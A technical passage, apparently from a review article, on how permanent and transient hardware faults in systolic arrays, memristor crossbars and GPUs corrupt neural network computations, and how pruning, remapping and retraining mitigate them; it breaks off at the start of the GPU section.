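1. During training, a penalty pushes each neuron's row of weights towards a combination of at most 32 smooth wave patterns.
2. At run time, the software reconstructs each row from these patterns and compares the reconstruction with the stored weights.
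3. If a few weights differ sharply from the reconstruction, the software treats them as corrupt.
4. It reconstructs the row again with little or no contribution from those weights, and uses the new values in their place.

The software repairs the neurons' sums in a similar way. The method works best when a fault leaves a few large errors in an otherwise intact row. Compared with an unprotected network, it roughly doubled the corruption that a network could accumulate before its prediction error rose by 5%, while interleaved SEC-DED increased it by a factor of 1.62. At a 50% rise in prediction error, the repair method's factor was 1.96, but SEC-DED's fell to 1.07 because so many words then had more than one error.

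Ma and Bloom also tested whether matrix layout mattered by injecting bursts of 3, 24 and 64 bits into row-major and column-major copies of the repaired networks. Averaged over the six networks, the column-major copies had 1.00, 1.01 and 1.00 times as much excess error as the row-major ones. Layout did affect some networks, but in opposite directions. With 64-bit bursts, the column-major layout reduced excess error by 24% in the jet-engine network and increased it by 16% in a particle-physics network.

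The exact form of the faults used in training made little difference. Ma and Bloom trained their networks by setting blocks of weights to zero or reversing their signs. Training with realistic bit-flip bursts of similar severity instead changed the average excess error by only 3.3%. As in the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, a network could become robust to structured faults without training on their precise pattern. All the networks compared also included the repair method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

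The number of strikes helps to explain why burst shape and layout had so little effect on average. The prediction error of the unprotected jet-engine network rose by 5% only after about 2.3% of its weight bits were wrong, or roughly 5,000 strikes. A network for predicting heat transfer in nuclear reactors reached the same point after about 130 strikes. With so many separate clusters, some fall on important bits and others on unimportant ones, and their effects largely average out. If a single bitline or row driver fails in the otherwise fault-free memory of a large model, there is no such averaging, and the result depends on which weights and bit positions that circuit serves.

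## Stuck-at faults in systolic arrays

Many AI accelerators, including Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), do most of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add circuits called processing elements. Each element exchanges data only with its neighbours. The chip reuses every element so often that one stuck bit can affect a large part of a neural network. A faulty arithmetic circuit corrupts every calculation that passes through it, whereas a faulty memory cell corrupts only the values stored in it. The memory's ECC does not detect these arithmetic errors because the stored weights are correct.

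### How the array multiplies matrices

In a weight-stationary array, each element holds one weight. Row $i$ receives input $x_i$, and column $j$ calculates the sum for one neuron, $y_j=\sum_i w_{ij}x_i$. In each clock cycle, an element multiplies its weight by the input arriving from the left and adds the product to the partial sum arriving from above. It then passes the input right and the new partial sum down.

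As an example, take a 3×3 array with the following weights and the input vector (1, 2, 3).

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&3&2\\3&4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row receives its input one cycle later than the row above, so that every input meets the right partial sum.

| Cycle | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1: 2×1 = 2 | | |
| 2 | Row 2: 2 + 1×2 = 4 | Row 1: 1×1 = 1 | |
| 3 | Row 3: 4 + 3×3 = **13** | Row 2: 1 + 3×2 = 7 | Row 1: 3×1 = 3 |
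| 4 | | Row 3: 7 + 4×3 = **19** | Row 2: 3 + 2×2 = 7 |
| 5 | | | Row 3: 7 + 1×3 = **10** |

The outputs are 13, 19 and 10. A second input vector can follow one cycle behind the first. If it is (8, 0, 1), its outputs of 19, 12 and 25 leave the array in cycles 4 to 6. With a long stream of inputs, nearly all the elements work in every cycle, and the chip loads each weight only once.

### One stuck bit in four places

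Suppose the bit worth 8 is stuck at 1 somewhere in or beside the centre element, which holds the weight 3. The table shows how the fault's location affects the outputs.

| Location of the stuck bit | Outputs for (1, 2, 3) | Outputs for (8, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 13, 19, 10 | 19, 12, 25 |
| Weight register | 13, **35**, 10 | 19, 12, 25 |
| Multiplier output | 13, **27**, 10 | 19, **20**, 25 |
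| Partial sum leaving the element | 13, **27**, 10 | 19, 12, 25 |
| Link bringing the input from the left | 13, **43**, **26** | 19, **36**, **41** |

With the fault in the weight register, the element multiplies by 11 instead of 3. A weight error $e$ in row $i$ changes one column's output by $e\,x_i$ and leaves every other column correct (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026, *FLARE*). The second input vector has a zero in that row, so the fault does not change its output.

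A fault at the multiplier's output adds 8 whenever that bit of the product should be 0, even when the input is zero. A fault in the partial sum also adds 8 when its bit should be 0. For the second vector, the partial sum at that point is 8, so the bit is already 1 and the fault is masked.

The faulty link does the most damage in this example because the centre element passes the wrong input to its right-hand neighbour, so both columns give wrong results. In a 256-column array, such a fault at the left edge of a row could corrupt all 256 outputs.

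The size of the error also depends on the width of the faulty circuit. Weights and inputs are often 8-bit integers, while partial sums usually have 32 bits to avoid overflow. A stuck bit in a weight register can change a product by at most 128×128, or 16,384, but a stuck high-order bit in a partial sum can change the sum by a billion.

In an output-stationary array, each element accumulates one result locally and forwards both the inputs and the weights (*SPMW*, 2026). A faulty accumulator therefore corrupts one neuron's output for one input vector in each block of results, whereas a faulty partial-sum path in a weight-stationary array can corrupt a neuron's output for every input vector. Agarwal, Chan and colleagues (2023) injected stuck-at faults into an RTL model and found that the resulting errors fell into well-defined spatial classes.

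### How one defect reaches many channels and layers

Most layers are too large for the array, so software divides the weight matrix into tiles and loads them one after another. On an array with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ goes to row $i \bmod N$ and column $j \bmod N$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs 256 tiles on a 256×256 array. One faulty element handles one weight from every tile, or 256 weights, with 16 in each of 16 neurons. The same 16 neurons can be wrong for every input to the network, and the element then affects the next layer in the same way.

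In a transformer, the same weights process every token, so the fault can corrupt the same output channels throughout a text. In a convolutional network, a common mapping assigns input channels to rows and output channels to columns, so a single element handles all the filter weights between a given input channel and a given output channel.

These repeated errors tend to have the same sign, as with a stuck memory cell. After a ReLU, a layer's inputs are never negative, so weights raised by a bit stuck at 1 can only increase the neuron's sum. The 16 errors in each neuron therefore add up instead of partly cancelling.

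### Four faulty elements out of 65,536

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early measurement in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*. They designed a 256×256 array modelled on Google's TPU, converted it to logic gates and fixed internal points of its arithmetic circuits at 0 or 1. They left out memory, which ECC can protect, and control logic, which occupies very little of the chip. They placed the faults uniformly at random and repeated each experiment ten times.

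The study plotted the accuracy of two fully connected networks against the number of faulty elements in the array. One network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other had three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and recognized speech sounds from the TIMIT dataset. With four faulty elements, or about 0.006% of the array, the speech network's accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected the high-order bits of an element's result, and the network's final outputs became much too large.

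An independent-flip test with the same number of faults would predict almost no loss. The speech network has about 12 million weights. If each occupies eight bits, four random flips give a BER of $4\times10^{-8}$. This is below the rates at which accuracy fell in the two experiments that Huang, Xue and colleagues compared.

The difference is largely due to reuse. Each element handles about 184 of the speech network's weights in one inference, so four faulty elements handle about 736. An injector that flipped one random bit in each of 736 different weights would affect as many weights, still at a BER of only $8\times10^{-6}$, but it would miss two features of the hardware fault. Random flips would mostly hit different neurons, whereas the four elements concentrate their errors in about 97 neurons, with seven or eight errors in each. Flips in stored weights also can't reproduce a fault in the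 partial sum, which can cause a far larger error than any weight could.

Transient flips in the array itself would do even less damage on average, because each would affect only the calculations in progress. Zhang and colleagues say that transient faults have little overall effect on accuracy, even at high rates, but they did not test this.

### Which stuck bits do harm

In *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators*, Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues found that over 93% of stuck-bit faults were benign in a small network, a version of the digit classifier LeNet run on a simulated 128×128 array. They tested 185 elements, with one stuck bit at a time on each signal entering or leaving the multiplier and on the incoming partial sum. They called a fault critical if accuracy on 100 images fell below 95% with 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, or below 90% with 16-bit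 arithmetic. The table shows the average percentage of faults that were critical.

| Faulty signal | 32-bit, stuck at 0 | 32-bit, stuck at 1 | 16-bit, stuck at 0 | 16-bit, stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multiplier input | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 2.18 |
| Second multiplier input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier output | 2.05 | 15.10 | 1.93 | 9.38 |
| Incoming partial sum | 11.06 | 24.37 | 2.00 | 15.38 |

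The partial sum was the most vulnerable signal, and bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0. Critical faults were concentrated in the sign and exponent bits. Surprisingly, there were almost no critical faults at the multiplier's inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that trained weights are small, so errors in them are small too. That is true of mantissa bits, but a top exponent bit stuck at 1 should turn a small weight into a very large one. Even if this fault were critical at both inputs of every 32-bit element, the share of benign faults would fall by less than one percentage point.

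These results appear to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. On average, 6.6% of single faults in the 32-bit elements are critical. At that rate, an array with four faulty elements has only about a 24% chance of containing a critical fault. Differences between the networks probably explain much of the discrepancy. LeNet has roughly 61,000 weights, or fewer than four per array element, compared with 184 per element in the speech network. The speech network also has to distinguish 183 classes instead of ten. The share of benign faults in LeNet is therefore a poor predictor of the share in larger models.

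In *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues (2020) used probabilistic model checking to examine the effects of polarity and position. This formal method considers every possible input and calculates the exact probability that the final output is wrong. To keep this feasible, they modelled a 4×4 array with 4-bit weights and inputs. The probability of a wrong output increased with the significance of the stuck bit and with the number of layers, which they varied from one to five.

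The model also contains a reason for bits stuck at 1 to be worse. If bit $b$ of an element's partial sum is stuck at 0, the sum loses at most $2^b$. If the bit is stuck at 1, the element also outputs $2^b$ in cycles when it has no data to process and should output zero. These stray values travel down the column, and the accumulator at the bottom adds them to the result. Kundu and colleagues call this the leaking effect. For a layer with $N$ neurons and an element in the $h$th row from the bottom, the total error is

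$$(2N-h+1)\times2^b$$

if the bit should have been 0 during the real calculation. On the 4×4 array, the error is five times the value of the stuck bit for an element in the top row and eight times for one in the bottom row. An element that a small layer does not use can also corrupt the result if it lies above the elements in use.

Kundu and colleagues found that faults nearer the bottom were more likely to change the output. They attribute this to there being fewer elements below the fault that could mask it. But adding more products doesn't cancel an earlier error, so the larger leak is probably a better explanation. The pattern had exceptions. For example, a bit worth 256 in the top row could leak four times, and the total of 1,024 wrapped around to zero in the 10-bit accumulator. An array that ignores the outputs of idle elements would have no leak, so position and polarity would matter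 less.

The model counts any difference in the output as an error, even if the predicted class stays the same. As a check, the researchers simulated stuck bits in the weights of an MNIST classifier. Accuracy fell from 97.72% to about 10% when the seventh bit was stuck at 0 and 11% when it was stuck at 1, which is roughly chance for ten digits. This confirms that bit position matters, but the simulation did not include partial sums, so it cannot confirm the effect of an element's row.

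### Pruning, retraining and reuse

Zhang and colleagues proposed fault-aware pruning, which requires knowing which elements are faulty and sets every weight assigned to them to zero. A faulty multiplier can produce a nonzero output even when its weight is zero, so they also added a bypass that carries the partial sum around the faulty element. The bypass increased the array's area by about 9%.

With pruning, the digit and speech networks lost almost no accuracy even when 25% of the elements, or about 16,000, were faulty. Four undetected faults had nearly halved the speech network's accuracy. Bypassing a faulty element removes an ordinary product from the sum, whereas leaving it active can add an error far larger than the sum itself.

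Retraining the remaining weights made the method work at higher fault rates. With half the elements bypassed, the digit and speech networks stayed close to their original accuracy only after retraining. The image classifier AlexNet was more sensitive because one bypassed element removed all the filter weights between two channels. With pruning alone, its accuracy fell markedly as faults increased, but retraining limited the loss to 8% with half the elements faulty. Retraining AlexNet for 25 passes through the training data took up to an hour. When 25% of the elements were faulty, five passes gave almost the same accuracy in about 12 minutes.

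The main drawback of retraining is that every chip needs its own version of the network. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out in *HyCA* that a car manufacturer might have to repeat a lengthy certification for each version. They also note that retraining can't guarantee the original accuracy for every set of faults.

*Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2025, first released in 2024) describes ways to keep a faulty element in use without new hardware. It covers a weight-stationary array with one bit stuck in a weight register or on a link between elements. Software compensates for the fault, for example by reversibly scaling the weights or inputs, or by fine-tuning the network with the fault present. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset, accuracy matched or came very close to the fault-free level in three floating-point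 formats. Execution time increased by 17.8% on average. Because the study deals with a single stuck bit, it doesn't establish that the approach would work for a cluster of faulty elements.

### Output-stationary arrays and clustered faults

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of stuck bits in an output-stationary array with 32 rows and 32 columns. Each element had 64 register bits, 32 of them in its accumulator. If each bit is faulty with probability $p$, an element contains at least one faulty bit with probability $1-(1-p)^{64}$. They ran the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 50 random fault patterns at each fault rate. When more than 1% of the elements were faulty, or about ten out of 1,024, accuracy mostly fell to zero. Some patterns caused a large drop at much lower rates.

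An output-stationary accumulator can compound the error from a stuck bit because it repeatedly reads back its own sum. If the bit worth 8 is stuck at 1 and the element adds a series of products that each equal 8, every addition after the first increases the error by another 8.

Manufacturing defects often cluster. Liu and colleagues compared random and clustered faults, using 10,000 fault patterns at each fault rate. They measured whether spare elements could repair the array and how much computing power remained, but not the accuracy of a network running with unrepaired faults. Conventional designs provide one spare element for each row, column or diagonal. If ten random elements fail in a 32×32 array, one spare per row can replace them all only about 22% of the time, because at least two of them usually share a row. Clustered faults are even more likely to share a row.

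The proposed *HyCA* design instead has a separate unit that can recalculate the results of any 32 elements, anywhere in the array. Its ability to repair the array was therefore insensitive to clustering, and its advantage over the conventional designs was larger when faults were clustered. Fault placement has long been known to matter for repair. *On Reconfigurability of Systolic Arrays* (Nayak, Santoro and Tan, 1991) showed that the number and spread of faults needed to defeat an array's bypass links depend on the length of its longest link, not on how many links it has.

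Clustering's effect on accuracy probably depends on whether the faults have been detected. In an unprotected weight-stationary array, several faulty elements in one column corrupt fewer neurons than the same number in separate columns. One high-order stuck bit may be enough to make a neuron useless, so clustering could reduce the damage. When faulty elements are pruned, clustering is more likely to be harmful. If a quarter of the elements fail at random, each neuron loses about a quarter of its inputs, but if the same number fill 64 complete columns, the neurons in those columns lose all their inputs. These could include up to 64 of the speech network's 183 output neurons. Zhang and colleagues assume random placement, so their pruning results may not apply to large clusters.

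### Are the assumed defect counts realistic?

A manufacturer would normally find an array with thousands of faulty elements during testing. Zhang and colleagues intended their method for manufacturing technologies with high defect rates, where discarding every imperfect chip would be too expensive. Chip designers can also include spare parts. According to *TEMP* (2025), Cerebras uses redundant cores to preserve a regular grid on its wafer-sized chips. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large inference accelerator, includes 16 spare columns for every 8,192 active ones, or 0.2%, which its designer describes as far more than a production process would need. Fault rates of 25% or 50% are therefore best seen as stress tests. Liu and colleagues found little published information about practical rates, so they tested a wide range.

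A small number of undetected faults is more plausible. *LLM-PRISM* lists three sources of permanent faults in deployed chips: manufacturing defects that escape testing, latent defects that become active early in a chip's life, and wear. Some of these faults are intermittent. Faults that escape testing are unlikely to be a random sample of all possible stuck bits, because a factory test should catch a bit that is always stuck and has a large effect. The four-fault experiment may therefore overstate the average harm from an undetected defect, but it shows how severe the harm can be.

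Tests run during operation can find faults that develop later. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) uses three test vectors to detect faults that affect sums flowing down a column and a fourth to detect faults in inputs flowing along a row. Such tests can identify a faulty column, but pruning or bypassing a single element also requires knowing its row.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues find the row of a faulty weight register by choosing test inputs that have no common factors. On the 3×3 array, the three rows could receive 3, 5 and 7. If the centre element's weight is too high by 8, the second column's output is too high by 40. Only 5 divides 40, so the fault must be in the second row. An error of 15 in the same weight would be ambiguous, because it would change the output by 75, which both 3 and 5 divide. A second test with different inputs resolves such cases.

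For 16-bit integers and arrays up to 256×256, one test identified the row with a probability above 98% and took less than 1% of the time needed to process one tile. The researchers checked their predictions with weights from the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The method assumes at most one faulty weight register per column, so it could fail on a vertical cluster, and it does not cover faults in multipliers or partial sums. *Strix* (2026) takes a broader approach. A separate circuit calculates row and column checksums in parallel with the array and uses them to locate and correct wrong results.

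## Stuck cells and failed lines in memristor crossbars

Like a systolic array, a memristor crossbar multiplies inputs by a matrix of weights, but it uses electric currents instead of digital multipliers and adders. A memristor is a component that keeps the resistance the chip sets, even without power. In a common type, resistive memory (ReRAM), voltage pulses form or break a thin conducting path through an oxide layer. The cells that store the weights also do the arithmetic, so a defective cell is both a memory and an arithmetic fault.

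The cells sit where horizontal and vertical wires cross. Each one stores a weight as a conductance $G$, the inverse of resistance. The chip applies input $i$ as a voltage $V_i$ on row $i$, and the cell in column $j$ passes a current $V_iG_{ij}$. The currents in a column add up on the shared wire:

$$I_j=\sum_i V_iG_{ij}.$$

In most designs, an analog-to-digital converter then turns each total into a number. Conductance can't be negative, so a signed weight usually needs two cells, and the chip subtracts one cell's current from the other's.

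### Four ways to damage one weight

In *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024) used a research chip with 20,000 cells, where a cell could hold any conductance from 133 to 233 microsiemens (µS). If a difference of 100 µS between two cells represents a weight of 1, a pair with $G^+=193$ µS and $G^-=133$ µS stores a weight of 0.6. The table shows what happens when either cell sticks at either limit.

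| Stuck cell | $G^+$, $G^-$ | Weight | Error | Best weight after reprogramming the other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 193, 133 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $G^+$ at high conductance | 233, 133 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| $G^+$ at low conductance | 133, 133 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| $G^-$ at high conductance | 193, 233 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| $G^-$ at low conductance | 193, 133 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Unlike a bit flip, a stuck cell causes an error that persists through every rewrite and depends on how far the intended conductance is from the stuck one. The error can't exceed one full weight in this encoding, so a stuck cell can't make a weight jump to 10³⁸, as a bit flip can in BF16.

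The last column of the table shows how far the healthy cell can compensate. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, counts a weight as lost only if both cells are stuck, which would be one weight in 10,000 with independent faults at a rate of 1%. This seems optimistic, because a pair with one cell stuck at either limit can represent only one sign. If positive and negative weights are equally common, half of all single faults reduce the weight to zero at best, and this affects about 1% of weights, a hundred times as many as the study's criterion counts.

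Many designs use cells with only a few levels and spread each weight over several columns. *Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays* (Jeon, Yeon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four two-bit cells whose place values are 64, 16, 4 and 1. The number 52 is stored as the digits 0, 3, 1, 0. If the first cell sticks at 3 and the third at 0, the stored value becomes 240.

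Damage to both cells of a pair can be milder than damage to one. Sawal and Wong (2024), in *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction*, simulated the circuit of a small digit classifier. When both cells stuck at the same conductance, their currents cancelled and the weight became zero, whether that conductance was high or low. Accuracy then stayed above 90% for most defect shapes until about 300 of the first array's 3,250 pairs were faulty. When the two cells stuck at different values within the working range, a small circular defect reduced accuracy to below 60%. Sawal and Wong say that defect covered about 10% of the pairs, but a circle of the diameter they describe would cover only about 1%, which would make the contrast even greater.

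### Programming noise and drift

Healthy cells also store weights imperfectly. Yousuf and colleagues accepted a cell as programmed if its conductance was within 16.66 µS of the target. Conductance can also drift over time. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) classes such effects as ordinary analog behaviour, separate from reliability faults. Averaging several copies of a weight reduces programming noise, and rewriting a cell can correct drift, but neither makes a stuck cell programmable.

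Variance alone does not show how differently stuck cells and programming noise affect the weights. In one 625-cell array on the research chip, 27 cells were stuck at high conductance and could not be programmed. The chip's network used only the weights −1, 0 and 1, with zero stored as two high-conductance cells. If the three weights are equally common, a stuck cell causes an error only in the third of positions that need low conductance, and the mean squared error per weight is about 0.029. Programming noise spread evenly over the permitted margin gives about 0.019. The noise adds a small error to every weight, while the stuck cells cause an error of a full unit in about 3% of weights.

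Noise can make a network perform poorly even without stuck cells. When Yousuf and colleagues used one copy of each output row, chosen to have no stuck cells, their network did worse than a simple linear classifier. Averaging three such copies brought it within one percentage point of its accuracy in software.

### Failed rows, columns and converters

A broken row wire has the same effect as setting one input to zero for every neuron in the array, because both cells of each pair lose the same voltage. A broken column is usually worse because it removes one side of the subtraction. Suppose a neuron has 25 inputs, all at full voltage, and loses its positive column. Each cell in the negative column still has a conductance of at least 133 µS, or 1.33 weight units, so the output is −33 or lower. A working neuron with 25 inputs can't go below −25. A short circuit between two columns merges their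 currents, which can make both outputs wrong.

To save area and power, several columns or arrays often share one converter. The research chip has 32 arrays of 25 × 25 cells, served by 25 analog-to-digital channels. A fault in one channel would corrupt one output line in every array, affecting the weights stored in 800 cells, or 4% of the chip, even if every cell works. A cell test that reads through the same channel could also wrongly flag all 800 cells as faulty.

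Spreading each weight over several columns can amplify a converter fault. If one converter reads all four columns in the earlier example and adds the same error to each reading, the total error is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 times the error in a single reading. If the same converter also reads the four negative columns, the errors cancel in the subtraction. A fault model therefore needs to include which columns each converter reads.

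### Defects measured on real chips

The most widely used defect rates come from *RRAM Defect Modeling and Failure Analysis Based on March Test* (Chen, Shih and colleagues, 2015), which tested an early prototype of a 4-megabit hafnium-oxide chip. Jeon and colleagues quote its rates as 9.04% of cells stuck at the lowest value and 1.75% at the highest. Papers disagree on which of these to call "stuck-at-0". Chen and colleagues traced some failure patterns to multiple shorts between bitlines. Jeon and colleagues scatter faults at these rates uniformly over all cells, which keeps the number of defects but discards their arrangement.

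Kopperberg, Wiefels and colleagues (2022) got a very different result from a more mature chip. In *Endurance of 2 Mbit Based BEOL Integrated ReRAM*, they rewrote two megabits of a 16-megabit, 28-nanometre test chip about 500,000 times. At most 22 cells were stuck at once, all at high conductance, and they were scattered at random without clusters. The researchers attribute the stuck cells to low voltage. Each cell shares the applied voltage with its transistor and wiring, so a cell whose resistance becomes too low receives too little to switch back. Many of the stuck cells recovered after a few cycles, so their faults were intermittent.

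| Chip | Stuck cells | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 4-megabit prototype, 2015 | 10.8% | Some patterns caused by shorted bitlines |
| One 625-cell array of the research chip, 2024 | 4.3% | Not classified |
| 2 megabits of the 28-nanometre chip, 2022 | 0.001% after 500,000 cycles | Random |

These rates span four orders of magnitude, partly because the last row covers wear and the others cover cells that failed initial tests or programming. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) states that more than 95% of cells typically work in leading crossbars, with some reports of 99% or 100%. Accuracy results at 10% stuck cells are therefore more representative of a poor prototype than of a good current chip.

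### Stuck values and flips at the same rate

*Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues, 2023) compares the two fault types directly. Its simulator, FLIM, models crossbars that perform digital logic inside the memory rather than summing analog currents. The networks are binary, so multiplication reduces to XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two input bits match. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times with different random fault positions.

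Stuck-at faults lowered accuracy more than bit flips at the same injection rate, both in every layer of a small digit classifier and in a range of larger networks trained on ImageNet. One likely reason is that stuck bits, like stuck memory cells, push a sum in one direction. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 products, half +1 and half −1, and 100 are faulty. If the faulty products are flipped, the sum changes by about 20 in a random direction. If they are all stuck at +1, only about 50 are wrong, but the sum rises by about 100.

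Accuracy also depended on how often flips occurred, and it was already close to normal when a flip occurred only once in every four operations. Failed columns did more harm than failed rows, which Staudigl and colleagues attribute to operations running in parallel along columns. But their arrays measured 40 × 10, so a column probably contained four times as many cells as a row. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of direction from the effect of the number of faulty cells.

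The damage also depends on the value at which a cell is stuck. Tests on three transformer models in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* confirmed that exponent bits in digital memory do far more harm when stuck at 1 than at 0. Crossbars show a similar asymmetry. *Hardware and software co-optimization for the initialization failure* (2020) reports that the image classifier ResNet-20 lost significant accuracy when more than 1% of weights were stuck at zero, or when more than 0.2% were stuck at +1 or −1. Most trained weights are close to zero, so forcing one to zero usually changes little.

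### Clustered and scattered defects

The direction of a cluster of stuck cells can matter as much as its size. Weights stuck at zero act like bypassed elements in a systolic array, so a full column of them cuts off all of one neuron's inputs. In a square array, a full row removes only one input from each neuron, which is about the same as the effect of randomly scattered faults.

Some models meant to represent clustered faults barely differ from models of independent faults. Dhingra, Ogbogu and colleagues (2024), in *FARe*, note that stuck cells tend to gather around fault centres. To represent this, they draw the number of faults in each crossbar from a Poisson distribution and scatter those faults uniformly across the crossbar. If the draw counts individual cells, a 128 × 128 crossbar with an average of 5% of its cells stuck has a mean of 819 faults and a standard deviation of 29, compared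 with 28 for independent faults.

Sawal and Wong (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors*, tested six spatial patterns of damage in the same digit classifier: a solid circle, a ring, a block of rows, a block of columns, everything outside a circle, and every other pair in a checkerboard. Circles and rows did the most harm in the output layer, while rings and damage outside a circle did the most in the first layer. Zeroing a weight could cause an error by removing evidence against a wrong digit. In one case, it removed a large negative contribution to the score for 7, and the circuit read a 6 as a 7.

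The researchers then trained a second network, with 330 parameters, to predict the correct digit from the circuit's ten output voltages. The table shows how much accuracy it recovered.

| Pattern in training and in testing | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same pattern: circle, ring, rows or columns | +30 to +40 points |
| Same pattern: checkerboard | +10 to +15 points |
| Ring and circle, either way round | +15 to +25 points |
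| Rows and columns, either way round | +10 to +20 points |
| Circle and its complement, either way round | under +10 points, with a loss of about 5 in one case |
| Checkerboard and any other pattern | under +5 points |

Of these patterns, the checkerboard is the most like an evenly scattered defect map, and a correction learned on it was almost useless for clusters. It is an imperfect substitute for random scatter because it is perfectly regular and damages about half the pairs, compared with roughly 10% to 40% for the other patterns. Sawal and Wong did not test random defects at the same rate, so their results show that the arrangement matters but not whether clustering raises or lowers accuracy overall.

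### Mapping and retraining around defects

A test can locate the stuck cells, and software can then place weights where those cells do little harm. *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019) does this by reordering the rows of the matrix. Without such measures, a 10% defect rate reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 50%. Dhingra and colleagues match blocks of data to crossbars, reorder rows within each crossbar, and limit the size of weights. With 5% of cells stuck, mostly at zero, their graph-processing networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

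Jeon and colleagues use the fact that a pair of cell groups can represent the same weight in many ways. In their example, two stuck cells turn a weight of 19, stored as 19 − 0, into 3 − 12, or −9. With four two-bit cells in each group, software could instead store the weight as 64 − 45, which uses the digits those two cells are stuck at.

The new layout adds redundancy by giving two rows the same input, so that two cells share each place value. The stuck cells raised the perplexity of the small language model OPT-125M from 27.67 to 460.55 with the older layout, but only to 32.17 with the new one, even though its weights had fewer levels.

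That benefit partly depends on the faults being scattered. If all four cells of a given place value are stuck, two in the positive array and two in the negative, the new layout leaves a gap in the range of possible weights. With 10.8% of cells stuck independently, the probability of this is $0.108^4$, or about 0.01%. If the same number of stuck cells formed solid patches in each array, neighbouring cells would nearly always fail together, and the probability would be close to $0.108^2$, or 1.2%.

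Clustering can also help, because it leaves more rows free of stuck cells. Yousuf and colleagues store several copies of each matrix and ignore any output row that contains a stuck cell. In simulation, their small network kept its normal accuracy with up to 35% of cells stuck at random. At the 4.3% rate measured on their chip, if cells fail independently, a 12-cell row has a 59% chance of containing no stuck cells, but a 128-cell row has only a 0.4% chance. *XBTorch* (2026), a simulation framework, applies the same method to larger arrays with 20% of cells stuck and reports that extra copies raised performance from below 40% to above 80%.

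All these mappings require a map of the individual chip's defects. The older search method that Jeon and colleagues improved takes 33 minutes for the image classifier ResNet-18 and more than seven hours for the larger VGG-16, and a manufacturer would have to repeat it for every chip and every new version of the network. Jeon and colleagues' method takes 15 seconds for ResNet-18 and about three minutes for VGG-16, but it still has to run once per chip.

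Retraining has the same limitation. *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. With 10% of the cells in one layer stuck at high conductance throughout training, accuracy on handwritten digits was 89.9%, and with 30% stuck it was 89.0%. Faults that appeared after training reduced accuracy much more. Adapting to one chip's defects therefore gives a network little protection against another's, as Stutz and colleagues found with low-voltage memory.

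The 2020 study of ResNet-20 also trained one network with new random defects for every image and tested it on 50 defect maps. This avoids retraining for each chip, but the training defects need to include the kinds found on real chips. If 10% of cells are stuck independently, the probability that all 128 cells in a given column are stuck is $10^{-128}$, so the network would never train with a completely failed column.

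## How one fault in GPU logic corrupts many outputs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of copies of the same short program at once, and these copies share circuits for scheduling, instructions and cached data. One fault in a shared circuit can put dozens or thousands of wrong numbers into a layer's output, even when every weight in memory is correct.

### How a GPU multiplies matrices

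Each running copy of the program is a thread. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time on different data. A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and each SM usually has two to four partitions. Each partition has its own warp scheduler, circuits for fetching and decoding instructions, and parallel arithmetic units, or lanes. The scheduler picks a ready warp, the decoder interprets the warp's next instruction once, and the lanes carry it out for all 32 threads.

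Most of this work in a neural network is general matrix multiplication (GEMM). It made up 70% to 86% of the operations in the image networks that Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) tested in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*. Multiplying matrices $A$ and $B$ gives an output matrix $C$ with elements

$$C_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}.$$

Software divides $C$ into tiles and assigns each tile to a block of threads on one SM. Suppose, for simplicity, that all three matrices are 1,024 × 1,024 and each tile is 16 × 16. A block then has 256 threads, one per output element, and each of its eight warps covers two rows of the tile. The block copies a 16 × 16 piece of $A$ and one of $B$ into shared memory, a small, fast store inside the SM. Each thread computes 16 products from these pieces and adds them to a running sum, and the block moves on to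 the next two pieces. After 64 steps, the tile is complete. Sixteen threads use each copied value, which saves time but also means that one wrong value can corrupt 16 sums.

### From a fault to a shape

The table shows what a single transient fault can do in this example, with matrices stored row by row in 32-bit numbers.

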